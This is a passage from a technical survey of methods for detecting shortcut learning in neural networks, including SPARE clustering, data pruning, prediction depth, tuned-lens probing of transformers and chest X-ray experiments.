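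It may even be possible to detect shortcuts after training has finished. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurred every Waterbirds training image and recorded whether a fully trained network changed its answer. The answer changed for about 70% of the conflicting images, 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Using the images whose answers changed to balance the training data raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, without group labels or the need to choose an epoch. Kumar attributes the changed answers to the network memorising conflicting images individually, which makes its answers fragile. But blurring also removes the bird's details while leaving the colours of the background, so a network that had learned to recognise birds could also change its answers. The evidence comes from a single run on one dataset.

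Averaging an image's predicted probability over all of training is another way to avoid choosing an epoch. In a chest X-ray dataset, *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) found three images of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with a much lower average than the others. All three came from the scanner with the most uneven mix of diagnoses. This suggests a scanner shortcut, but three images are very little evidence.

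### How SPARE separates the groups

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, use more of the output than whether it is right or wrong. Their method, SPARE, groups the outputs within each class during the first epochs. It is based on an analysis of a two-layer network in which each input is a sum of three vectors:

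*x* = *v*_c + *v*ₛ + noise

Here *v*_c is the core feature of the input's class and *v*ₛ is a spurious feature that may also occur in the other class. At the start of training, a wide network of this kind behaves almost like a linear model. After *t* steps of gradient descent, each feature's contribution to the output in favour of a class is approximately

core: *A* · *t* · ‖*v*_c‖² · (examples in the class) / *n*

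spurious: *A* · *t* · ‖*v*ₛ‖² · (examples in the class with *v*ₛ − examples in the other class with *v*ₛ) / *n*

where *n* is the size of the training set and *A* is the same constant in both lines. In Waterbirds, 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds appear over water, a difference of 873, and there are 1,113 waterbirds in all. By this formula, water contributes more than the bird if its squared length ‖*v*ₛ‖² is at least 1.27 times that of the core feature.

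For a waterbird on land, the spurious contribution has the opposite sign because land is much more common among landbirds. The outputs for one class therefore split into two groups, and the gap between them grows with every step. The split is clear if the agreeing examples greatly outnumber the conflicting ones and the noise is small by comparison.

A second result concerns the point where the linear approximation has converged. It depends on a feature's noise-to-signal ratio *R*, the standard deviation of the noise along that feature divided by the feature's length. If the classes are balanced and conflicting examples are rare, the core feature's contribution to the output on agreeing examples is at most about

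√2 · *R*ₛ / *R*_c

plus terms that shrink as the dataset and the input dimension grow. The labels are +1 and −1, so a bound of 0.14, for a core feature ten times as noisy as the spurious one, means that the network nearly ignores the core feature.

This happens because both features predict the label equally well on examples where they agree, but each also adds noise to the output. To minimise squared error, a linear model gives more weight to the less noisy feature. In the simplest case, with no conflicting examples, each feature's contribution is inversely proportional to the square of its noise level, so a core feature that is five times as noisy as the shortcut contributes one twenty-fifth as much. A model can therefore rely more on a background that looks much the same in every picture than on an animal that appears in many poses.

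Yang and colleagues found that on coloured digits, the network's output depended almost entirely on colour until the second epoch. On Waterbirds, the output barely changed when they showed the network only the background, but changed a lot when they showed it only the bird.

### Clustering the outputs of one class

SPARE clusters the outputs for each class with k-means. For two clusters, k-means starts with two centres, assigns every output to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its outputs, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. In an invented example, ten training photographs are labelled "cow", and after one epoch the network assigns that label the probabilities below.

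| | Large cluster | Small cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cow" | 0.90, 0.90, 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.92, 0.93, 0.93 | 0.48, 0.54 |
| Final centre | 0.915 | 0.51 |
| What the photographs show | Cows on grass | Cows on sand |
| Weight of each photograph | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Chance of drawing each photograph | 6.25% | 25% |

If the centres start at 0.93 and 0.48, the first assignment already gives these clusters. JTT would list only the photograph at 0.48, since the network still classifies the one at 0.54 correctly, but clustering finds both cows on sand. Clustering also avoids the problem of rare labels, because it compares each photograph only with others of the same class.

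SPARE uses the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters. For each output, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, averaged over all outputs. A value near 1 means the clusters are tight and well separated, and the score in this example is 0.94.

In the second round of training, SPARE draws each photograph with a probability proportional to

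(1 / size of its cluster)^*λ*

With *λ* = 1, each cluster supplies half the cows drawn. With *λ* = 2, the two cows on sand would make up 80% of the cows drawn. Yang and colleagues used *λ* = 1 when the silhouette score was at least 0.9, and 2 or 3 otherwise. They say this needs no further tuning, but the rule does not specify when to use 2 or 3. They used 3 for Waterbirds, which had scores of 0.886 and 0.758, and 2 for another dataset with scores between those values.

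They chose the epoch at which clusters of the validation images best matched the known groups, as measured by the lowest recall of any group, where recall is the share of a group that its cluster captures. The search covered only the first one or two epochs and did not require training a second network for each candidate, so it took much less compute than tuning JTT, but it still used group labels. For CelebA, they clustered the representation just before the last layer instead of the output, because that gave better worst-group accuracy.

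### What SPARE found

Yang and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on four datasets. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and an object beside the car are spurious features.

| Method | Group labels used | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| JTT | Validation images | 74.5% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 55.8% |
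| SPARE | Validation images | 83.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO | All training images | 78.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 75.2% |

These scores measure repair as well as detection. Yang and colleagues got 86.2% on Waterbirds when they combined SPARE's clusters with JTT's way of repeating examples. So better detection accounts for about 3 of the 8.5 points between JTT and SPARE, and the sampling rule accounts for the rest. CelebA provides more direct evidence of better detection, since SPARE's clusters there corresponded mainly to gender and JTT's list mainly to hair colour.

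Yang and colleagues also applied SPARE to Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, frog and insect, and has no known shortcut or group labels. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and examined the clusters after 2, 4, 6 and 8 epochs. The network often misclassified frogs as insects, and the clusters for the insect class showed that this was because many insects were photographed on green leaves. At epoch 8, the network correctly classified 100% of the 18,974 images in one insect cluster but only 36% of the 7,026 in the other. Heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced its predictions showed that the network still relied on the leaves at the end of training.

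The leaf shortcut in frog images is SPARE's best evidence as a detector, because the method had no prior information about the leaves. But all nine classes split into one cluster with nearly perfect accuracy and another with much lower accuracy. Such a split shows that some images are easier to classify than others, and a person had to look at the images to recognise a shortcut. After retraining, accuracy on frog images that conflict with the leaf shortcut rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. Those percentages are consistent with a test group of only 26 images, in which case retraining corrected a net three of them.

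Later work has not clearly beaten SPARE's scores on Waterbirds and CelebA, but XRM comes within a few points without any group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also uses no group labels. On Waterbirds, its method matches or narrowly beats methods tuned on labelled validation groups, but it trails them on one other dataset. Qiu and colleagues' staircase experiments remain a serious objection to all methods that depend on an early window in training, since a network that learns both features at once may never produce two clean clusters.

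### Spurious signals too weak to separate the examples

Waterbirds and the coloured digits have very strong spurious signals. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) studied weaker ones in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*. They trained a network to tell men from women in CelebA portraits, using a training set where some men but no women wore glasses. The network then often misclassified women with glasses, who could not appear in any list of training examples because the training set had none. Even when half the men wore glasses, these men were not noticeably easier to learn than the others, so neither an error list nor the speed of learning could identify the men with glasses.

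The same paper shows that a few examples can be enough to create a shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked images by the network's error early in training. They then drew a line through 100 images of one class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set) and trained with the line present. When the line was on the 100 easiest images, the network relied on it in the first epochs but later stopped, and it misclassified almost no test images of another class because of the line. When the line was on the 100 hardest images, the network misclassified nearly all such test images. A warning in the first epochs would therefore have been a false alarm for the easiest images but correct for the hardest.

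The likely reason is that the line reduces the loss much more on hard images, since the network can already classify easy ones by their core features. A test with text gave a similar result. Adding the word "never" to the 100 hardest contradictions in MultiNLI reduced worst-group accuracy to 1.04%, compared with 55.22% for the 100 easiest and 67.42% without the added word.

Mulchandani and Kim therefore rank the examples in each class by their error early in training, delete a small share of the hardest, and train again. This improved accuracy on women with glasses and required no group labels or tuning. Removing up to 97% of the easiest portraits with glasses did not help. The deletion probably has to come before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that rare spurious correlations remained after a trained network was trained further without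 the examples that caused them.

The same procedure would do harm if the spurious signal were strong, because the hardest examples would then mostly be the ones that conflict with the shortcut, which JTT and SPARE are designed to emphasise. Deleting them makes the network rely on the shortcut even more, as Roder and Schweighofer's experiment on Waterbirds showed. Mulchandani and Kim instead use group labels for the training images and delete the hardest examples only within the groups that agree with the shortcut, which gave 90.9% on Waterbirds. A ranking by difficulty is therefore not enough to decide whether the hardest examples should get more weight or be deleted. The choice depends on how strong the spurious signal is, which is usually hard to determine without knowing what the signal is.

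## How to measure the layer at which a prediction is settled

Prediction depth uses a network's intermediate layers as well as its last layer, whereas error lists and output clusters use only the last layer's output. An example's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which all later probes agree with the network's final prediction. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur introduced it in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) as a measure of how much computation an example needs. By this measure, an image whose prediction is settled after two layers is easier than one that needs twelve.

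### The algorithm

The calculation has four steps:

1. Train the network and choose where to probe it. Baldock and colleagues probed the raw input (layer 0), a series of layers in the middle and the final softmax output. In VGG16, an image network with thirteen convolutional layers, this gave 15 probes, numbered 0 to 14.
2. Set up a nearest-neighbour probe at each of these layers, using the stored representations of the whole training set.
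3. Run the example to be measured through the network and note the label that each probe gives it, with 30 neighbours voting.
4. Start at the last probe and move back towards the input for as long as the probes agree with the network's final prediction. The layer where the agreement stops is the prediction depth.

If *c*ⱼ(*x*) is the label from the probe at layer *j* and *ŷ*(*x*) is the network's final prediction, then

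prediction depth of *x* = smallest *l* such that *c*ⱼ(*x*) = *ŷ*(*x*) for every *j* ≥ *l*

Suppose a network with six probes classifies a picture of clothing as a coat.

| Layer | Label from the probe | Do this probe and all later ones give "coat"? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dress | No |
| 1 | Coat | No |
| 2 | Dress | No |
| 3 | Coat | Yes |
| 4 | Coat | Yes |
| 5 | Coat | Yes |

The prediction depth is 3. The probe at layer 1 also gives "coat", but this does not count because the label changes back at layer 2. With two classes, a random probe would match the final prediction half the time, so counting the first match would give many examples a low depth by chance.

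Under the strict rule, one late disagreement can change the depth a lot. If the probe at layer 4 had given "dress" by 16 votes to 14, the depth would have been 5. Late changes do happen. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) reports that in two image networks, probes on intermediate layers tended to be more accurate than probes on the last layer. If the last probe disagrees with the network, the example has no depth, but Baldock and colleagues found this in fewer than one example in 10,000.

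Measuring depth requires no further training, but it takes a lot of memory and many comparisons. The first convolution in VGG16 turns a 32 × 32 photograph into 65,536 numbers. Storing that layer's output for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 takes about 13 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Comparing each image with all the others takes 2.5 billion distance calculations per probe. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023, *Beyond Distribution Shift*) shrank each representation to a grid of 8 × 8 positions to reduce the memory and computation needed for large X-rays. Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025, *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*) compressed the representations and used an approximate search for neighbours.

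Linear probes like those of Alain and Bengio would need much less storage, but they fit the training data too easily. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe after the first convolution of VGG16 already separated the whole training set, so nearly every training image would have had a depth of about 1. Nearest-neighbour probes stay inaccurate until the layer groups images of the same class together. Using 3, 10 or 30 neighbours changed the probes' accuracy no more than retraining the network from different random starting weights did.

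### Why the final prediction is the reference

The probes have to match the class the network predicts, not the true class. Baldock and colleagues chose this criterion so that one rule would cover all examples. If the probes had to match the true class, a misclassified example would usually have no depth, since its last probes would agree on the wrong class.

The choice also means that mistakes can have a low depth, so a low depth shows that an answer was easy to reach but doesn't show that it was correct. For example, if every probe predicts "camel" for a cow on sand and the network does too, the depth is 0 even though the answer is wrong. Meng and colleagues found such a mistake in a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, which classified a truck without a cabin as a ship at a very low depth.

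A network that has fitted its training data predicts the given label for each training image, even if that label is wrong. The depth for a training image therefore shows how many layers the network takes to group it with others that have the same label. For a held-out image, the depth shows how many layers the network takes to reach whatever class it chooses. Baldock and colleagues trained many networks on different parts of CIFAR-10, so they could compare the two depths for the same image. The pictures labelled "bird" show the four extremes, in which each depth is either low or high.

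| Depth when held out | Depth when in the training set | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Birds flying against a blue sky, which look like aeroplanes |
| High | Low | Ostriches |
| High | High | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

Mislabelled images fall into the same category as the birds in the sky, because they also look like members of another class. A high depth in training therefore does not show whether a label is wrong or is correct but conflicts with the background.

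On the 100 CIFAR-10 images closest to the ostrich category, the full network was right 25% of the time, while a probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. For most of these images, the later layers changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. This is not a general way to correct mistakes, because selecting the images required knowing their prediction depths from training runs that included their labels.

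### What prediction depth tracks

Baldock and colleagues tested ResNet-18, VGG16 and a plain network of seven fully connected layers. They used CIFAR-10, its hundred-class version CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For each of the twelve combinations of network and dataset, they trained 250 networks with a random tenth of the training data held out, and another 25 on all of it. Each training image was therefore held out from about 25 of the 250 networks.

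Depths agreed closely between networks trained from different random starting weights. They also agreed between architectures, more closely between the two convolutional networks than between VGG16 and the fully connected network. In ResNet-18, the average depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell in the same order, except that it was higher on SVHN (95%) than on Fashion-MNIST (93%).

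Consistency is the share of networks that gave the most common prediction for a held-out image, right or wrong. The average prediction depth set a lower limit on this share that fell linearly as depth rose. Nearly every network gave the same answer for images with a low depth, but the networks often disagreed on images with a high depth. Using the same networks to choose the most common prediction and to count agreement inflates the shares slightly, but the depth in a single network also predicted how much 24 other networks agreed on test images.

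Predictions with a low depth were also correct more often on average. The exceptions were images that the majority of networks got wrong. For these, a low depth meant nearly all the networks made the same mistake. Networks that had all learned the same shortcut would produce this pattern.

Examples with greater prediction depth also tend to be learned later in training. The iteration learned is the first training step from which the network's prediction for an example always matches its final one, which is the rule for prediction depth applied to training steps instead of layers. The two measures were positively correlated in all twelve combinations. Baldock and colleagues also gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. VGG16 first classified the mislabelled images by their original class and learned the random labels only later in training. After training, the probes showed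 the same order across the layers, with the original class in earlier layers and the random label in later ones.

The last comparison was with two margins. The output margin is the gap between the network's highest and second-highest class scores, and the input margin is the smallest change to the pixels that would change the predicted class. Over 25 VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a test image's average depth correlated at −0.70 with its output margin and −0.69 with its input margin, both on a logarithmic scale. Examples with low depth therefore tend to lie far from the boundary between classes.

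Training settings can change depth even when the images and architecture stay the same. Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 to separate horses from deer with a loss that does not fall with extra confidence once a picture is classified correctly. They also computed each update from all 4,096 training images and used a very low learning rate. The average output margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the probes separated the classes only in the last few layers. Changing only the loss or only the optimiser did not have this effect. Accuracy also fell from 87.6% to 69.5%, so part of the change may reflect a poorly trained network. Even so, comparing depths between networks trained in different ways is risky.

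### Networks that are only partly trained

Early in training, the neighbours of an example may be almost evenly split between two classes even at the last layers, so a single neighbour could change the depth. Murali and colleagues use 29 neighbours, an odd number, so two classes cannot tie. They treat a layer's vote as invalid if the share for one class is less than 0.1 from one half, and they leave the example's depth undefined if any of the last three probed layers has an invalid vote.

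| Votes for the leading class | Share of 29 | Distance from one half | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.586 | 0.086 | Invalid |
| 18 | 0.621 | 0.121 | Valid |

If the last three probes give 24, 17 and 26 votes for "cow", the depth is undefined because 17 is below the threshold of 18, even though "cow" gets the most votes in all three. If the second probe gave 18 votes, the depth would be defined and the usual rule would apply. The threshold filters out most accidental agreement. If each neighbour's vote were a coin toss, a probe would be invalid 73.5% of the time, and three independent probes would all be valid less than 2% of the time.

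In a DenseNet-121 (a 121-layer image network) trained on chest X-rays, the number of examples with an undefined depth fell during training, while the number with a depth of 88 rose by a similar amount. These totals don't track individual images, but the network probably came to settle most of the undefined examples in its late layers.

In their extension, Murali and colleagues also change the reference, looking for the layer from which the probes agree with one another rather than with the network's output. This makes almost no difference in a fully trained network, but in a partly trained one the last probes could agree on a class that the network does not predict.

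They report that their results are insensitive to the number of neighbours between 5 and 30. But if the threshold stays at 0.1, the number of undefined examples must depend on the number of neighbours. With five neighbours, the closest possible vote is 3 to 2, a share of 0.6, so no vote would be invalid. The rule as stated also covers only two classes, and a task with more classes would need a different threshold.

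### How stable the scores are

The order of the datasets by average depth stayed the same across four runs by Murali and colleagues. Depths of individual images are probably less reliable. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 forty times and compared several scores of example difficulty, including the iteration learned but not prediction depth. They averaged each score over five runs and compared it with the average over five other runs. The median change in an image's rank was 3% to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000. When they used the averages to divide the images into an easy half and a hard half, 5% to 20% of the images switched halves. Scores generally varied more for harder images, which are the most important ones to identify when searching for conflicting examples.

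The scores also depended on the architecture. For most scores, the values for eight images were enough to tell whether the network was a VGG16 or a ResNet-20.

Kwok and colleagues also found that the difficulty scores mostly measure the same thing. A single component explained about 85% of their variation, and even the least related pair of averaged scores had a rank correlation above 0.6. Any two reasonable measures of difficulty would probably correlate, so the correlation between prediction depth and the iteration at which an example is learned is weaker evidence of a special link between layers and time than it first appears.

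A score calculated from one checkpoint tends to be less stable than a score that combines many. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) found this when comparing scores over five runs, and its own combined score had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the five-run average. Prediction depth uses a single checkpoint. One network may be enough to compare large groups of images, but a list of individual images should be based on depths averaged over several networks.

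Another option is to average different scores, as *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) does, because a single score can reflect membership of a particular subgroup instead of difficulty. But researchers looking for shortcuts often want to find such subgroups, so averaging could remove the signal.

### Whether the measure works for transformers

Meng and colleagues say prediction depth suits networks with meaningful intermediate representations, such as fully connected and convolutional ones. Most language models are transformers, and their "classes" are the 100,000 or more tokens (words and pieces of words) that could come next. For these models, researchers usually replace the neighbour search with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an earlier representation.

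Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed that this can fail because different layers may represent the same information differently. Their tuned lens first converts the representation *h* with a learned matrix *A* and vector *b*:

tuned lens(*h*) = logit lens(*Ah* + *b*)

They fit *A* and *b* separately for each layer, so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The fit doesn't use the true answers, which reduces the risk that the probe learns the task itself.

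They then calculated prediction depth for Pythia 12B, an open language model with 143 saved checkpoints, and compared it with the iteration learned on eleven multiple-choice tasks. The rank correlation was positive on all eleven tasks with the tuned lens, with a median of 0.53, but negative on two with the logit lens. The table shows the highest and lowest tuned-lens correlations and the two tasks with negative logit-lens correlations.

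| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a practical solution (PiQA) | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| Recognising duplicate questions (QQP) | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| Deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| Deciding whether one text implies another (RTE) | 0.156 | 0.347 |

So the measure carries over to at least one large transformer, but the result depends heavily on the probe and the task.

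The settling layer may also vary less between predictions in newer language models. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) applied the same settling rule to six open models. In five of them, more than half of the generated tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share was 85% for gpt-oss-20B and 33% for Llama 3.1 8B, the only model without further training after pre-training. If most predictions settle near the end, depth is less useful for telling them apart. However, Hu used the logit lens, which may make predictions appear to settle later than they do. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got interpretable predictions before layer 21 from the tuned lens but not from the logit lens.

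Some patterns across layers also arise without any learning. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) found that in text, image and speech transformers, the top-ranked prediction tends to settle at an earlier layer than the second, and the second at an earlier layer than the third. The same order appeared in a text transformer with random weights, so measuring an untrained copy of the network is a useful control.

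A prediction can also have a low depth merely because it is common. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used the tuned lens on Pythia-6.9B and found that the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. On a sentiment task, the intermediate layers on average favoured "positive" until the last layer. A review that the model finally labels "positive" could therefore have a low depth whatever its content.

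Nearest-neighbour probes can also falsely suggest a shortcut when one class is much larger than the others. In Waterbirds, 77% of the training images show landbirds, so at a layer that carries no information about the bird, most of an image's 30 nearest neighbours would almost always be landbirds. Landbirds could then have a depth of 0 even if the network used no shortcut. Comparing depths only among images with the same predicted class avoids this false alarm.

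## Detecting shortcuts from prediction depth during training

A network should need many layers to settle its predictions on a hard task. If it settles a large share of them in the first few layers, it may be relying on something easier than the intended task. Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a shortcut detector on this idea in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, an earlier version of their *Beyond Distribution Shift*.

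### Harmful and benign spurious features

The method has three premises:

1. A spurious feature becomes a shortcut only if it is easier to learn than the core feature.
2. Early layers tend to learn easy features, and later layers tend to learn hard ones.
3. Networks learn easy features earlier in training than hard ones.

From these premises, Murali and colleagues conjecture that the easy features that early layers learn in the first epochs are potential shortcuts. The second and third premises can conflict. For example, image networks can learn object shape early in training but mainly in late layers.

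The first premise separates harmful spurious features from benign ones. *Beyond Distribution Shift* defines a spurious feature as harmful to a model if breaking the feature's link to the label makes the task harder for that model, and as benign otherwise. Suppose a network must sort pictures of numbers into odd and even. In one dataset, every odd number has a white patch beside it. In another, every odd number has a prime number in the corner and every even number has a composite one. Both additions predict the label perfectly, but telling primes from composites is harder than telling odd from even, so the network would probably ignore the corner number and lose nothing if its link to the label were broken.

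The earlier version of the paper instead compared how hard it is to predict the spurious feature and the label from the image. It treated a spurious feature as a potential shortcut if the feature was easier to predict than the label. This comparison fails when the feature and the label always agree, as they do in several of the paper's experiments, because the two prediction tasks are then identical.

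Both definitions depend on the model as well as the data. Suppose every image contains a white patch of the same size, and its position indicates the class. A fully connected network has a separate weight for each pixel, so it can easily learn the position. But some networks, such as Deep Sets, treat their input as an unordered collection and sum a contribution from each element. If the elements are pixel values, the patch adds about the same number of white pixels in every class, so it doesn't help the network predict the label and is benign. If only one class had a patch, the network could identify that class from the extra white pixels, even without their positions.

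How well a feature predicts the label also matters. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that when a planted texture was less predictive early in training, but just as visible, networks did better on images where the texture conflicted with the label. Degrading the images did not prevent the shortcut when the texture still predicted the label. A spurious feature that is harder to learn than the core feature could also do harm if the core feature is unreliable, because the network could then lower its loss by using both.

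### The procedure

After each epoch, one computes the prediction depth of the training images and plots a histogram of the depths, with a separate bar for images whose depth is undefined. One then judges whether the histogram has a peak in the early layers that is implausible for a task that hard. Comparing the task with reference tasks can help. For example, one might expect recognising Japanese characters to be harder than recognising digits but easier than recognising animals and vehicles in photographs.

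If the peak looks suspicious, one inspects what the early layer responds to. Murali and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions that most increase a chosen output. Grad-CAM needs an output that changes smoothly with the representation, but a nearest-neighbour vote changes in jumps. They therefore replace the vote with a weighted share:

score for a class = (sum of *e*^(−*d*/*s*) over neighbours in the class) ÷ (sum of *e*^(−*d*/*s*) over all neighbours)

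Here *d* is a neighbour's distance from the image and *s* is the median of these distances, so closer neighbours get more weight. The heatmap shows which parts of the image make it resemble stored images of that class at the chosen layer. A person must decide whether those parts are relevant to the task. The heatmap does not show whether later layers use the same information.

### Planted shortcuts

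The Dominoes experiment tested whether networks ignore spurious features that are harder than the core feature. Each input consisted of two small images, with the spurious feature on top and the core feature below, and each image perfectly predicted which of two classes the input belonged to. Murali and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 four times on each pair of datasets, then blanked out the top image and measured accuracy. This core-only accuracy should stay high if the network relies on the core feature and fall to about 50% if it relies on the shortcut.

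The pairs came from MNIST (handwritten digits), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. One spurious feature was a version of KMNIST with a 5 × 5 pixel white patch on the images of one of the two classes. The numbers in brackets are mean prediction depths.

| Spurious image | Core image | Spurious depth minus core depth | Core-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | +4.6 | 99.5% |
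| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | +2.9 | 98.95% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5.0) | +1.8 | 98.30% |
| KMNIST with patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | −1.1 | 68.78% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | −1.7 | 50.75% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5.0) | −2.8 | 50.48% |

Ordinary test accuracy was at least 98.9% for every pair, so it did not distinguish the networks that had learned a shortcut. Core-only accuracy stayed above 98% when the spurious image was harder and fell to about 50% in two of the three cases where it was easier.

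In the remaining case, the patch beside an MNIST digit, the average was 69% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Networks with different random starting weights differed in whether they relied on the patch or the digit. Murali and colleagues attribute this to the small gap of 1.1 layers between the two features. They also conjecture, without evidence, that a small gap lets training reach a wider variety of solutions. When the spurious and core features are about equally hard, a measurement on one network may not apply to another trained in the same way.

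The experiment supports the distinction between harmful and benign features, but the reported mean depths may not apply to it. The same values appear in the paper's next experiment, which used VGG16 on full datasets with ten classes, while the Dominoes experiment used ResNet-18s with two classes. Difficulty is supposed to depend on the model and the task, so the exact gaps between datasets could differ, though their order is probably similar.

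The next experiment used all ten classes of KMNIST. Murali and colleagues added a white patch to every image, at a position that depended on the class, and trained one VGG16 on these images and another on the originals. The mean prediction depth was 1.06 with the patch and 5.25 without it. The patch made the characters easier to classify than MNIST digits, which was the warning sign of a shortcut. Heatmaps showed that layer 1 responded mainly to the patch. On the original images, the network trained with the patch was right about 8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while the other network was right about 98% of the time.

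This case is extreme because the patch perfectly identifies the class and is readable after one layer. There is also a comparison network to show what the depths should have been. Most real datasets have neither an obvious patch nor a clean copy on which to train a comparison network.

### Shortcuts in X-rays

Two further experiments used X-ray datasets in which an image's source predicted its diagnosis. In one, the COVID-19 images came from public GitHub repositories and the COVID-negative images from ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the other, 90% of the pneumonia images came from the CheXpert collection and 90% of the healthy ones from MIMIC-CXR. Murali and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on each dataset. Both prediction depth plots had a very high peak in layers 1 to 4, although diagnosing either disease from an X-ray is hard even for people.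 Heatmaps at layer 4 highlighted areas outside the lungs.

The chest-drain experiment is a more realistic test because all the images came from the NIH collection. The task was to detect pneumothorax, which doctors treat by inserting a drain, so a drain in the X-ray is a sign that somebody has already diagnosed it. The plot was less concentrated in the early layers than in the previous two experiments, but it still had peaks there. Heatmaps highlighted chest drains in some images and irrelevant artefacts in others.

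Murali and colleagues found that the network was worse at detecting pneumothorax in patients without drains. Its AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax patients with drains and 0.74 for those without, using the same healthy patients in both comparisons. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The NIH collection does not label drains, so the researchers trained another network to find them, using MIMIC-CXR images whose written reports mentioned drains. Some of the drain labels are therefore probably wrong.

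Other work has found similar gaps. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, cite an earlier NIH result of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. They trained their own networks on 24,000 CheXpert images and got 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without on other CheXpert images. The gap was larger on NIH images, where the same networks got 0.81 and 0.66. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from one dataset or one set of labels, but drains may not account for all of it, since patients with drains may also have a more visible pneumothorax.

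Murali and colleagues also compared prediction depth with a measure of difficulty that takes less compute, the uncertainty of a group of simple models. On the small image datasets, linear models ranked the tasks in the same order as prediction depth and detected the KMNIST patch. For the NIH images, they added a convolutional layer to each model, and the measure then detected simple artefacts but missed the drains. Even when they trained one of these models to recognise drains, its AUC was only 0.58. Drains are therefore too complex for a very simple model to recognise, but a DenseNet-121 can still use them as a shortcut.

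### Photographs with spurious backgrounds

NICO++ is a collection of photographs sorted by object and context, so researchers can choose which backgrounds go with which animals. Murali and colleagues selected training images in which 90% of cows stood on grass and 90% of birds were on water, then reversed the pairing in the test images. A ResNet-18 reached 97.2% accuracy in training and 59.9% in the test, and its prediction depth plot peaked at layer 1. Heatmaps at that layer highlighted mostly background.

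They then trained on a balanced dataset with equal numbers of cows and birds on each background. Prediction depths shifted towards later layers, and test accuracy rose to 80.2%. A second task, telling dogs from lizards, also produced a peak at layer 1. Accuracy on that task was 87.2% in training and 63.9% in the reversed test. They report no balanced version of the second task.

The balanced control is useful because it removes the correlation while keeping the same animals and type of network. A network with an early peak can still use some information about the animal as well as the background. This one must have, because it got 59.9% of the reversed test images right, and a network that used only the background would have got most of them wrong.

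Part of the shift may also come from the probes, because their votes depend on the labels of the stored training images. If most images with grass show cows, then a cow on grass will have mostly cows as neighbours at any layer that groups images by colour. The early probes can give the right label even if the later layers ignore the background. In the balanced dataset, about half of those neighbours would be birds, so the probe at the same layer would no longer reliably predict "cow". Probing both networks with the same balanced set of stored images would help separate a change in the network from a change in the probes.

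### How soon the peak appears

In the chest-drain experiment, the plot already had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88 after the first epoch. The peaks at layers 4 and 40 stayed nearly the same size for the rest of training, while the one at layer 88 grew. In the other datasets with shortcuts, the early peak was visible by the second epoch. Accuracy and AUC curves did not reveal the shortcut at any point.

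This could save a lot of computation, because someone could stop the training run and correct the data. However, one epoch can still be long. The NIH collection has 112,120 images, so an epoch with batches of 32 would take about 3,500 weight updates. The plots are also not usable before training starts. At that point, most images had an undefined depth and the rest formed noisy patterns that Murali and colleagues consider uninterpretable.

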